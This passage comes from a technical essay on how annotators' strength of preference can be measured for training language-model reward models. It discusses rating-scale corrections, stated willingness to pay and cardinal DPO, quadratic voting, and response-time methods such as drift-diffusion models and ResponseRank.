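For 1,394 PRISM participants, the correction reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Fitting each participant separately, without the move towards the average, reduced it by 7.0%. The reduction was 7.6% when Raj used earlier ratings to predict later ones, so people's use of the scale is fairly stable. The correction needs at least five ratings per person to help, and it made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

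Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and correcting the slopes as well increased that reduction by about one percentage point. Offsets cancel out when one person compares two responses, so only the slope resembles the length of a preference vector. The correction didn't change how often the model predicted the preferred response, because applying a positive slope and an offset doesn't change the order of one person's options.

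Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency were related to the slopes or the offsets. After correcting for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. A developer therefore can't replace individual corrections with a correction for each demographic group.

### A habit of rating or mild feelings

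Ben may use a narrow range out of habit. Perhaps he never gives anything above 60, and his 2-point gap reflects as strong a preference as Ana's 20-point gap. If so, dividing each person's ratings by their slope would correct for the habit and make their preferences comparable.

But Ben may care less than Ana. If so, the same division erases a real difference and gives him as much influence as her. This loses the same information as scaling preference vectors to unit length, even though the developer asked about strength and Ben answered honestly. If Ben's range is only a habit, though, leaving the ratings alone would wrongly give Ana ten times as much influence.

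PRISM's slopes can't settle the question, because both explanations predict the same ratings. Raj finds that the slopes differ much more than rating noise would produce and attributes this mainly to differences in values, but stable rating habits would also make them differ by more than noise. Someone with strong but unusual preferences can also have a low slope. If most people want detail and Hugo wants jokes, his ratings will hardly follow a reward model trained on everybody, however much he cares.

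The same correction reduced error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. These raters weren't reporting what they wanted, so mild preferences can't easily explain why some of them gave lower scores or used a narrower range. This suggests that rating habits account for part of the variation in PRISM too, although the similar gains could have different causes.

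Asking Ben to rate other things would give better evidence. If he rates a delayed flight, a ruined meal and a bad answer all between 45 and 55, he probably has a habit of using the middle of the scale. If he uses the full range for flights and meals but not for answers, he probably doesn't care much about answers. Someone who has only mild preferences about everything would look like someone with this habit, which is one reason to ask what people would give up, such as money, for an improvement.

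### Ratings without a preference behind them

Both explanations of Ben's ratings assume that he has a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later.

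The researchers looked for cases in which one annotator had rated very similar material more than once. In PluriHarms, 36% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They report 20% for PRISM, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their average difference of 23.7 points across all PRISM pairs. Both can be true only if those 20% of pairs differed by at least 59 points on average.

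In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the ratings differed by 15 points or more. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no preference to report. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes in using the form, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

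These proportions come only from ratings chosen because they were inconsistent, so they don't show that most PRISM ratings are meaningless. The categories also depend on how the researchers interpreted each exchange. If people judge a response partly against others they have just seen, a greeting could get different ratings even if no one answers at random.

Wording also affected the ratings. When PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical terms.

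Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference in ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would then favour people who rate nearly everything as harmful, whether or not they judge harm better. The researchers didn't test whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

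Strength labels can record a strong preference where the annotator has none. Someone who doesn't care which of two greetings a model uses might rate one at 10 and the other at 100. The margin loss would then require a wide gap between their rewards, and the scaled loss would give the pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. In a plain comparison, the same careless answer would have no more weight than any other.

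Repeating a few questions would identify many of these answers. If Ben has no preference between two greetings, the gap between his ratings should change sign between repeats and average near zero. If he keeps giving A 50 and B 52, he has a stable preference, though it may be a mild one or a strong one that he reports on a narrow scale.

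## Asking annotators what an improvement is worth in money

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. A two-point gap on a rating scale can mean different things for different people, but what someone would pay for a better answer can be compared with what they pay for other things. Whitfill and Slocum asked about money because plain comparisons have a problem even when a developer has only one person to please.

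### Why choices can't identify the better model

A developer has to choose between whole models, and each may be better on different prompts. Suppose model 1 gives Ana a better answer about mixing medicines, model 2 suggests a better name for her cat, and the two are otherwise identical. Her choices between responses give each model one win. She would make the same choices whether she cared mostly about the medicines, and so preferred model 1, or mostly about the cat's name, and so preferred model 2. An algorithm that receives only her choices must pick the same model in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

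This is Whitfill and Slocum's proof that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from ordinal comparisons alone. More comparisons don't help, because both versions of Ana would answer all of them identically. The result applies to RLHF, DPO and anything else that learns only from which response won. They also followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run to see whether training makes such trade-offs in practice. The average loss fell, but by the end of the run it had risen on 27% of the examples. Mislabelled pairs could explain some of these increases.

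The proof assumes that people choose without error. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model instead, the share of times they choose a response carries information about strength. Whitfill and Slocum reply that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would each win almost every comparison. If each wins 99% of the time, the model gives both the same reward gap, 4.6 times the choice temperature. Trivial differences can produce very consistent choices if they are easy to see. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, and a single choice can't show how often people would make it.

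### One multiplier for all prompts

To work out what a developer would need to know, Whitfill and Slocum treat a model as a collection of lotteries over responses, one for each prompt. If a person's preferences between models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of a model π is

U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The reward r(x, y) has to reflect how often the prompt comes up as well as how good the response is. Another reward function r′ ranks all models in the same order if and only if

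r′(x, y) = a r(x, y) + b(x)

The constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but the positive multiplier a must be the same for all of them. The proof relies on U being an average. If two averages always rank models the same way, one must be a straight-line function of the other, with slope a. Changing a model's response to just one prompt then shows that r′ − a r can't vary between responses to that prompt.

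Suppose the better medical answer adds 50 to Ana's total and the better cat name adds 2, so model 1 leads by 48. Doubling all her rewards doubles the lead. Adding 1,000 to the reward for every response about the cat raises both models' totals equally. But multiplying only the cat rewards by 30 makes the better name worth 60, so model 2 leads by 10.

Scaling Ana's preference vector to unit length changes only a, so her ranking of models stays the same, but normalising each prompt separately, as GRPO does, can change it. GRPO divides by each prompt's standard deviation. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), this creates a "difficulty bias" in training on questions with right and wrong answers, giving extra weight to those the model nearly always or almost never gets right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight as 1/√(p(1 −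 p)), where p is the model's success rate. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts 2.3 times as much at 95% as at 50%, whatever the question is about.

Developers can avoid this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, using a reward model trained on preferences. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 57% to 61% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61% to 68% on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the reward model's errors when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good. Win rates can't show whether the model also made better trade-offs between important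 and unimportant prompts, because they count every prompt equally.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends keeping the division because it helps optimisation. One of its variants draws each prompt with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The division gives a prompt with twice the spread half the weight in each update, but the prompt comes up twice as often, so the original differences between prompts are preserved on average. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would also preserve them within that batch.

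### Fitting rewards to payments

Whitfill and Slocum released CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 judgements by five labellers. The pairs of responses came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, a labeller chose the better response and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. The labellers estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing a response. One recorded value was 6.34, for a full answer about data structures when the alternative was only the error message "#NAME?". Another was 0.13, for a slightly more informative definition of "nuclear family".

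The reward model learns from these payments by minimising

Σᵢ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ′) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is what the labeller would pay to replace response yᵢ with yᵢ′. The margin loss used with strength labels never penalises a reward gap for being too wide, but this loss does. If Ana would pay $2 and the current gap is 5, training narrows it. Rewards therefore can't grow without limit when she chooses with perfect consistency, as they can under the Bradley–Terry model.

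When several people price the same change, the best-fitting reward gap is their average payment, so a minority with strong preferences could outweigh a majority with weak ones. If 70% of users would pay $1 for a new option and 30% would pay $100 to avoid it, the fitted reward is −29.3, whereas pooled comparisons gave a similar option +0.05. Averaging payments requires a dollar to represent the same amount of utility for everybody.

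Cardinal DPO applies the squared error directly to the language model. It replaces the reward gap with λ times the change in the log-odds of writing yᵢ′ instead of yᵢ. At the best fit, training multiplies those odds by exp(pᵢ/λ). With λ = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 for an improvement worth $1 and 20 for one worth $3. A user who would pay more for every improvement would get a model that moved further from its starting point. A longer preference vector has the same effect under a KL penalty.

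In their training runs, however, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments so that their standard deviation matched that of rewards from the Bradley–Terry model. This made the penalty equally strong for both methods, but it also let the developer rather than the labellers set the overall strength of steering. Only the relative sizes of the payments affected the result.

### How well payments predict what people want

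The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge the models as wholes. For each prompt, labellers chose the better response and said how much the improvement was worth in money. They then said which model they preferred overall. The training methods were used only to set the mix of the two models. In this setting, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, while cardinal DPO favours the model whose wins have the higher total price.

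Cardinal DPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These percentages sum to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller was indifferent, which must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO four times.

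This is good evidence that payments capture trade-offs within one person that a count of wins misses. But the labellers may have strengthened the result, because someone who has just priced three improvements can add up those prices when asked for an overall verdict.

Whitfill and Slocum also used each method's rewards to predict payments held out of training. The squared error was 56% lower for cardinal DPO. But cardinal DPO trains on squared error, which leads a model to predict small gaps when its predictions are uncertain. Predicting small gaps can lower the error even if the predictions don't distinguish large payments from small ones. The correlation between predicted and stated payments would be a better test.

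They also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that the distribution of payments is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This argument is weak because the model's logistic noise describes repeated judgements of one pair, while the spread of payments across thousands of pairs depends on which pairs the researchers collected.

In a simulation, a reward model stood in for the user. Cardinal DPO received the exact reward difference for each pair, while DPO received only its sign. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that monetary values would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many labels. That conclusion applies to labels without errors, but people make errors when they label.

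The gains were much smaller with the real payments. Every row of the table except the last shows how often the trained model ranked the labeller's preferred response higher.

| Test | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
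| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the first five rows, so neither method learned much about the labellers' preferences. Cardinal DPO gained most on the pairs with high payments, as intended, but its advantage depends heavily on the KL penalty. When the penalty was ten times weaker, the payment-weighted scores were 47% for DPO and 76% for cardinal DPO. When it was 2.5 times stronger, they were 23% and 28%, both far worse than chance. Cardinal DPO scored higher each time, but the results varied so much that the size of the benefit is hard to estimate.

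DPO beats cardinal DPO on style, which fits the theory. If labellers would pay little for polish, cardinal DPO will sacrifice polish for substance. Whitfill and Slocum regard this as better prioritisation, and it is if the eventual users would pay similar amounts for the same improvements. Users with different priorities, such as Hugo, who mainly wants jokes, might disagree.

### Stated payments and real payments

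The labellers never had to pay the amounts they stated, and economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. They measure it by comparing what people say they would pay with what they, or others, pay when the money is real. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the bias is modest, citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005). It covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies, and in the median comparison the stated value was 1.35 times the real one.

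The same analysis found that the ratios were severely skewed, with some far above the median. Other reviews report larger typical errors. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons and found that stated values averaged 3.2 times real ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that they averaged about twice real ones. A skewed distribution would produce averages above the median, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

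If Ana overstated every payment by the same factor, the ranking of models would stay the same, because the factor would act as the common multiplier a. Uneven overstatement can change the ranking. Suppose the better medical answer is worth $3 to her and the better cat name $1. If she overstates the value of the answer by a factor of 1.35 and the value of the name by a factor of 5, she will report $4.05 and $5, and the developer will choose the wrong model. The skew in the ratios makes uneven overstatement plausible, and Whitfill and Slocum did not test for it.

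*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* supports reducing the bias with "cheap talk", which warns people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, recommends asking people how certain they are of their answers and using that certainty to adjust their stated payments until they match real contributions.

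Developers could also infer prices indirectly, by having people choose between responses that come with different prices. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) compared indirect methods with direct questions, using 115 results from 77 studies. Indirect methods overstated real payments by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, according to *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's institute, the Marketing Center. This contradicts what marketing researchers have often assumed, that indirect methods are more accurate. So if payments must be hypothetical, asking people directly what they would pay is a reasonable choice.

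Replacing the labellers with a language model would be cheaper, but the model's prices may be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences. They asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and separately for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as a second offer. If prices measure a single utility that is linear in money, the two kinds of answer should agree once listed prices are taken into account. The disagreement between them persisted even after averaging over repeated answers.

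The same kind of check would work on people. If Ana would pay $3 to replace response C with B and $2 to replace B with A, she should pay $5 to replace C with A. A large discrepancy would show that her payments don't behave like differences in utility.

### Whose dollars count

A dollar usually matters less to someone who has more of them, so money is not the common unit of utility needed to compare people's preferences. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, $2 is worth as much utility to Ana, who earns $20,000, as $20 is to Ben, who earns $200,000. Adding up what they would pay would give Ben ten times Ana's influence for the same strength of preference.

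The assumption that utility is linear in money can also fail for one person, because it implies that Ana's five-thousandth dollar is worth exactly as much to her as her first. The approximation is harmless for a single payment of 50 cents, but the labellers averaged about 5,000 judgements each, and someone who offered $1 every time would owe $5,000. Separately, the most Ana can offer for an answer that might save her life depends on her savings as well as on how much she wants it.

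Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. This is variance normalisation, and it can reverse a group's decision, as it did for Grace, Hugo and Ines. It removes the effect of income and any overall difference in how much the labellers care.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with their uniqueness theorem, since multiplying rewards by a constant loses nothing. But the theorem covers a single preference, and the division uses a different constant for each labeller. They address this gap in a footnote, where they say that the preference to satisfy is the developer's, so different people's preferences don't need to be combined. On this view, the five labellers are all giving imperfect measurements of the same thing. If Ana's numbers run ten times higher than Ben's, she is using different units and her numbers should be rescaled.

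That defence is coherent, and it suits a company with one standard of quality. It also fits how the labellers worked, since they received bonuses for agreeing with one another, which encourages people to report what others would say instead of what they want themselves. Some labels were multiples of the value of a reference improvement rather than amounts of money. These labels measure how much more one improvement matters than another to the same person, so they can't be used to tell which people care more.

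The defence doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether Grace needs detail more than Hugo wants humour. Keeping the raw dollar amounts would preserve some of that information, but the amounts also depend on each person's wealth. The developer could collect people's incomes and adjust for them, but the adjustment would only be as accurate as its assumption about how much a dollar is worth to someone at each income.

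With only five labellers, even a single shared standard is in doubt. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged. Long sessions may also change how people answer. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that each further question provides information but also makes respondents adapt to the task, so their answers may predict real behaviour less well.

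### A budget of votes

Quadratic voting makes people give something up without using their own money. In Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten's *Who cares?* (2024), each person received 100 credits to spend on votes for or against ten policies. One vote on a policy took one credit, two votes took four, three took nine, and so on. Exaggerating on one policy therefore left fewer credits for the others.

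The squared price encourages people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Someone with v votes on an issue pays 2v + 1 credits for the next one. If every vote has the same effect, an issue that matters twice as much justifies paying about twice as much for the last vote, which means buying about twice as many votes. If each vote cost one credit instead, the best strategy would be to spend everything on the issue that mattered most.

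The squares of the votes add up to the credits spent, so every ballot that uses all 100 credits has length 10. Quadratic voting with equal budgets is thus another way of scaling preference vectors to a fixed length. Grace's weights on detail and humour are (10, 0), so she would cast 10 votes for detail. Hugo and Ines, with weights (−0.6, 0.8), would each cast 6 votes against detail and 8 for humour. Detail loses by 2 votes, just as it lost by 0.2 when their vectors had unit length. People may leave credits unspent, but someone with mild preferences has no reason to do so if they can't use the credits elsewhere.

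The method seems to measure one person's priorities well. Cavaillé and colleagues randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to quadratic voting, to an ordinary scale from strong opposition to strong support, or to that scale plus a question about personal importance. They then gave people chances to act on their opinions, for example by donating part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a campaign group. Moving from one end of the scale to the other predicted a larger change in donations under quadratic voting than under the ordinary scale, by 0.59 standard deviations for gun control and 0.37 for immigration. The difference was close to zero for the length of letters to senators about the minimum wage.

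Adding the importance question reduced quadratic voting's lead, and the remaining lead was statistically clear for gun donations but not for immigration. Quadratic voting also had a higher dropout rate, 6% against 1%. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) similarly found that quadratic voting predicted how people would divide $35 of winnings among charities better than ordinary scales did, and that medium and large voting budgets worked better than small ones.

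A fixed budget can still help minorities with strong preferences if they care less about other issues. Casella and Sanchez (2018), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, tested this with California residents and four ballot proposals. Quadratic voting sometimes let a minority win and produced higher welfare than majority voting, because people could move votes from issues they hardly cared about to ones that mattered to them. However, a fixed budget gives no extra influence to someone who cares more about everything.

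Annotators could use the same system by dividing 100 credits among ten comparisons, but their votes would depend on which comparisons appeared together. If one batch contained ten equally important medical questions and another contained ten equally trivial questions about cat names, Ana would buy about three votes on every comparison in both. That would erase differences between prompts, much as GRPO does, unless each batch mixed prompts of different importance or Ana could save credits for later. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that the list of issues may affect the votes, and that two people who each spend nine credits on a proposal may not care about it equally.

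Selling the credits instead of handing them out equally would let people show how strongly they feel overall. Grace would keep buying votes until the next one cost more than it was worth to her, so she could cast far more than Hugo. But Gitcoin's *quadratic voting* points out that wealthier participants could then buy disproportionate influence, which is also the problem with adding up dollars.

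## Inferring strength from how fast people choose

Ratings, payments and votes all require annotators to answer an extra question. The time they take to choose is easy to record and may contain some of the same information. If Ana chooses between one pair of responses at a glance but hesitates over another pair, she probably feels more strongly about the first choice. Psychologists have a mathematical model of this link that can, in theory, separate how strongly people want something from how carefully they choose. The evidence from people comparing language-model responses is much less encouraging.

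### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, someone comparing A with B accumulates noisy evidence and decides when the total reaches one of two boundaries. After t seconds, the total is

E(t) = u·t + W(t)

where u is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and W(t) is random noise whose variance grows by one each second. The person chooses A if the total reaches a first, and B if it reaches −a first. A cautious person has a larger a, which makes decisions slower but more consistent. The chance of choosing A and the average decision time are

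P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average time = (a/u) tanh(au)

The function tanh is close to 1 when au is large. When u is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a choice temperature of 1/(2a), so the model adds a prediction about time without changing the prediction about choices. With a = 1, it gives:

| Utility difference (u) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
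|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 seconds |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 seconds |

In the last two cases, people choose the preferred option almost every time. With a difference of 3, they choose the worse option about once in 400 tries, so telling 3 from 6 would take a very long record of choices. But people take half as long to choose when the difference is 6. If a is known, estimating a difference of 3 from choices alone takes about 34 times as many choices as estimating it from choices and times together. When people are nearly indifferent, times add almost nothing, because the choices already vary. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved that when utility is a weighted sum, the error of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the utilities. Adding times makes the error grow far more slowly.

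Response times can also separate utility from caution. Suppose Ana has a utility difference u of 2 and a boundary a of 0.5, and Ben has 1 for both. Both pick the better response 88% of the time, because au = 1 for both, but Ana takes 0.19 seconds on average while Ben takes 0.76. If we count each choice as 1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average time, we get u/a, which is 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Multiplying this by au and taking the square root gives 2 and 1, the correct utility differences.

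This works only because the model gives Ana and Ben the same amount of noise. More general versions multiply the utility difference by a sensitivity, β, which measures how quickly a person takes in evidence. If Ana's β is twice Ben's, she will produce exactly these choices and times even if she cares no more than he does. The model therefore replaces the assumption of equal temperatures with one of equal sensitivity. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's *Time will tell* (2018) acknowledges this. To infer a population's total welfare from its response times, it has to restrict how the link between utility and time varies between people, and it compares that restriction to assuming that people's units of utility are comparable.

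### Finding one person's favourite snack

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes an early application with the more modest goal of finding a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. The system repeatedly picks a pair of options to show, then estimates the person's preference vector from the ratio of average choice to average time taken to choose.

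Li and colleagues used three existing datasets. In one, 42 people chose between gambles over foods. In another, 31 people compared snacks with a fixed reference snack, and in the third, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person and used it to simulate new choices and response times. On all three datasets, the system identified the favourite more reliably with response times than without them. The parameters came from real people, but the model generated the test data, so the test could not show what happens when people depart from the model.

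The fitted boundaries differed a lot between people, from about 0.7 to 2.5 for the food gambles. These differences don't matter for finding one person's favourite, but they distort the length of the estimated vector. The new method estimates w/a, whereas choices alone give 2aw. If two people have identical preferences but boundaries at opposite ends of that range, the person with the higher boundary will have a vector about 3.5 times as long as the other's when it is estimated from choices alone, and the other person's will be about 3.5 times as long when the new method is used. Scaling to unit length removes both errors.

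### Hearing a minority through its speed

Pooled choices barely show whether a user would lose 100 or 10 from a new option, but response times could. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight every choice by a function of its response time. With boundaries at 1 and −1, a choice made in 0.1 seconds counts as 9 units of utility in favour of the chosen option, and one made in one second counts as 0.16.

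They prove that the average of these weighted choices approaches the population's true average utility difference, even if each person makes just one anonymous choice. With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1, which no method can guarantee from single comparisons without response times. The proof lets people's utilities differ but assumes everyone has the same boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a similar assumption, fixing the boundaries at one half and minus one half for everyone. It shows that, with these boundaries, a model can adapt to new people's rewards from choices and response times but not from choices alone.

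Very strong preferences also produce decision times too short to measure. At a temperature of 1, the boundaries are at 0.5 and −0.5, so someone who would lose 10 decides in 0.05 seconds on average, and someone who would lose 100 decides in 0.005. That 45-millisecond difference would be hard to detect among ordinary variations in how long people take to read and click.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated direction was about 4 degrees from the target, while the standard fit was off by between 6 and 7 degrees, so the method improved an estimate that was already close. The test provides little evidence about length because it compared only directions. The target was also an average of vectors fitted to each person's choices, and the lengths of those vectors already mix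 the strength of preferences with the consistency of choices.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

ResponseRank makes weaker assumptions about time. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. A group might contain one annotator's choices, or one annotator's choices between texts of similar length. The method sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order with the loss

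−Σⱼ log [ exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sₖ)) ]

where sⱼ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in the jth fastest comparison, and the inner sum covers that comparison and all slower ones. The 1 comes from an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which sits at the bottom of every ranking and pushes the real gaps above zero. If a group contains only one comparison, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

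Suppose the reward model gives two of Ana's choices gaps of 2 and 1. The loss is 0.72 if she made the first choice faster and 1.53 if she made the second faster. In the second case, training will push the gaps toward the opposite order. The loss is the same whether she was faster by a tenth of a second or a minute, which protects the method from outliers but discards the size of the time difference.

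To test whether a model has learned strength, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation. They draw random pairs of items and correlate the true absolute differences in utility with the predicted ones. Suppose three responses have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and a model predicts 0, 2 and 3. The model ranks every pair correctly, but the true distances are 1, 2 and 3 while the predicted ones are 2, 1 and 3, so the correlation is only 0.5. Predictions of 0, −1 and −3 would score a perfect 1 despite reversing every preference, so the measure needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

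The Pearson Distance Correlation doesn't change when all the predicted utilities are multiplied by ten, so it can't be used to check whether a model has learned the overall length of a preference vector. Calculating it also requires the true utilities, which researchers know only in simulations.

### Simulated times and real ones

The first experiments simulated both the choices and the response times. Each of the 100 runs had 50 training comparisons, split into five groups representing annotators who choose at different speeds. The table gives the Pearson Distance Correlation, followed by accuracy on new comparisons.

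| How the simulation worked | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked across all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness in choices; times fall as utility differences grow | 0.53, 78% | 0.67, 82% | 0.42, 73% |
| Bradley–Terry choices with separately generated noisy times | 0.53, 77% | 0.68, 81% | 0.38, 71% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50, 76% | 0.56, 78% | 0.33, 70% |

Ranking response times within groups always helped, though it helped least under the drift-diffusion model, where the times were noisiest. Ranking them across all groups was worse than ignoring them, because it wrongly counted fast annotators as having strong preferences.

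The next experiment used real annotators and language-model responses from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs. Four of 227 annotators judged each pair, and the dataset records how long each judgement took. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using one annotator's choice per pair and several signals of preference strength. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark.

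| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry training) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Annotators' response times | 47.2 |
| Annotators' own labels, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Real response times were no more useful than random numbers. Accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs was also nearly equal, at 72.4% with real times and 72.2% with random numbers. Ranking by agreement raised the score by 3 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, so the method itself can work. But measuring agreement takes four judgements per pair, and people also agree about trivial differences such as typos.

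A third set of experiments, on simulated robots and driving, measured strength by the difference in true score between two stretches of behaviour, as calculated by the simulator, rather than by response times. Without added noise, ResponseRank led to a higher average final score in three of the four tasks, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Although response times motivated the method, it has failed with human times and succeeded with simulated times, simulated scores and human agreement.

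### What else slows people down

MultiPref may be an unusually hard test because its recorded times cover more than the choice itself. Annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, labelled the strength of their preference and explained their choices. For a typical annotator, time correlated at 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05, partly because annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts. These figures don't rule out a stronger link between time and how strongly each annotator felt. If Hugo instantly chose a joke that the other three annotators disliked, his speed could reflect a strong preference but would look misleading when judged against agreement.

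Reading time is a problem even without a long form. In the snack and food experiments, people spent an estimated 0.1 to 1.9 seconds on everything other than deciding, such as taking in the options, but reading two long responses can take minutes. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded where users looked and moved their mouse while reading language-model responses. They read the left response faster than the right one. They also moved more slowly through long responses and spent more of their time near the beginning. The same preference could therefore look stronger or weaker depending on the layout.

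Better experiments could reduce this error. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 162 people read an incomplete sentence and pressed a key when they were ready to see two possible completions, so the researchers could time the reading and the choice separately. Separating the two is harder with full responses, because people start forming a preference while they read. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, and their own 2026 test used choices about money. The more direct evidence on whether annotators' times help train a reward model therefore still comes from MultiPref, and it is negative.

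Caution causes a different problem, because people may be most careful when they care most. Suppose Ana compares two names for her cat. The utility difference is 1 and her boundary is 1, so she takes 0.76 seconds on average. She then compares two answers about mixing medicines. The difference is now 2, but she raises her boundary to 3 because a mistake would be serious, and her average time rises to 1.5 seconds. ResponseRank would treat the choice about medicines as the weaker preference. Comparing her only with herself doesn't help, because her caution changed from one prompt to the next. Fatigue, boredom and growing experience can also change an annotator's speed during a session.

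Comparing choices within one annotator removes stable differences in reading speed, caution and sensitivity, and the simulations show how much those differences can matter. But it also prevents comparisons of preference strength between annotators. If Ana takes 1 second over one pair and 2 over another, while Ben takes 10 and 20 over the same pairs, their rankings are identical. The method can't distinguish slow reading from weaker preferences in Ben's case, and his rankings would stay the same if all his preferences became ten times stronger and his choices correspondingly faster.

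To compare them, a developer could time both people on questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and use the results to estimate each person's caution and sensitivity. If Ben were ten times slower on these questions too, his slowness in choosing between responses would be weak evidence of how much he cares. But this correction assumes that people are as cautious and as quick to take in evidence when judging responses as when comparing numbers. They may not be, as Ana's caution about medicines shows.
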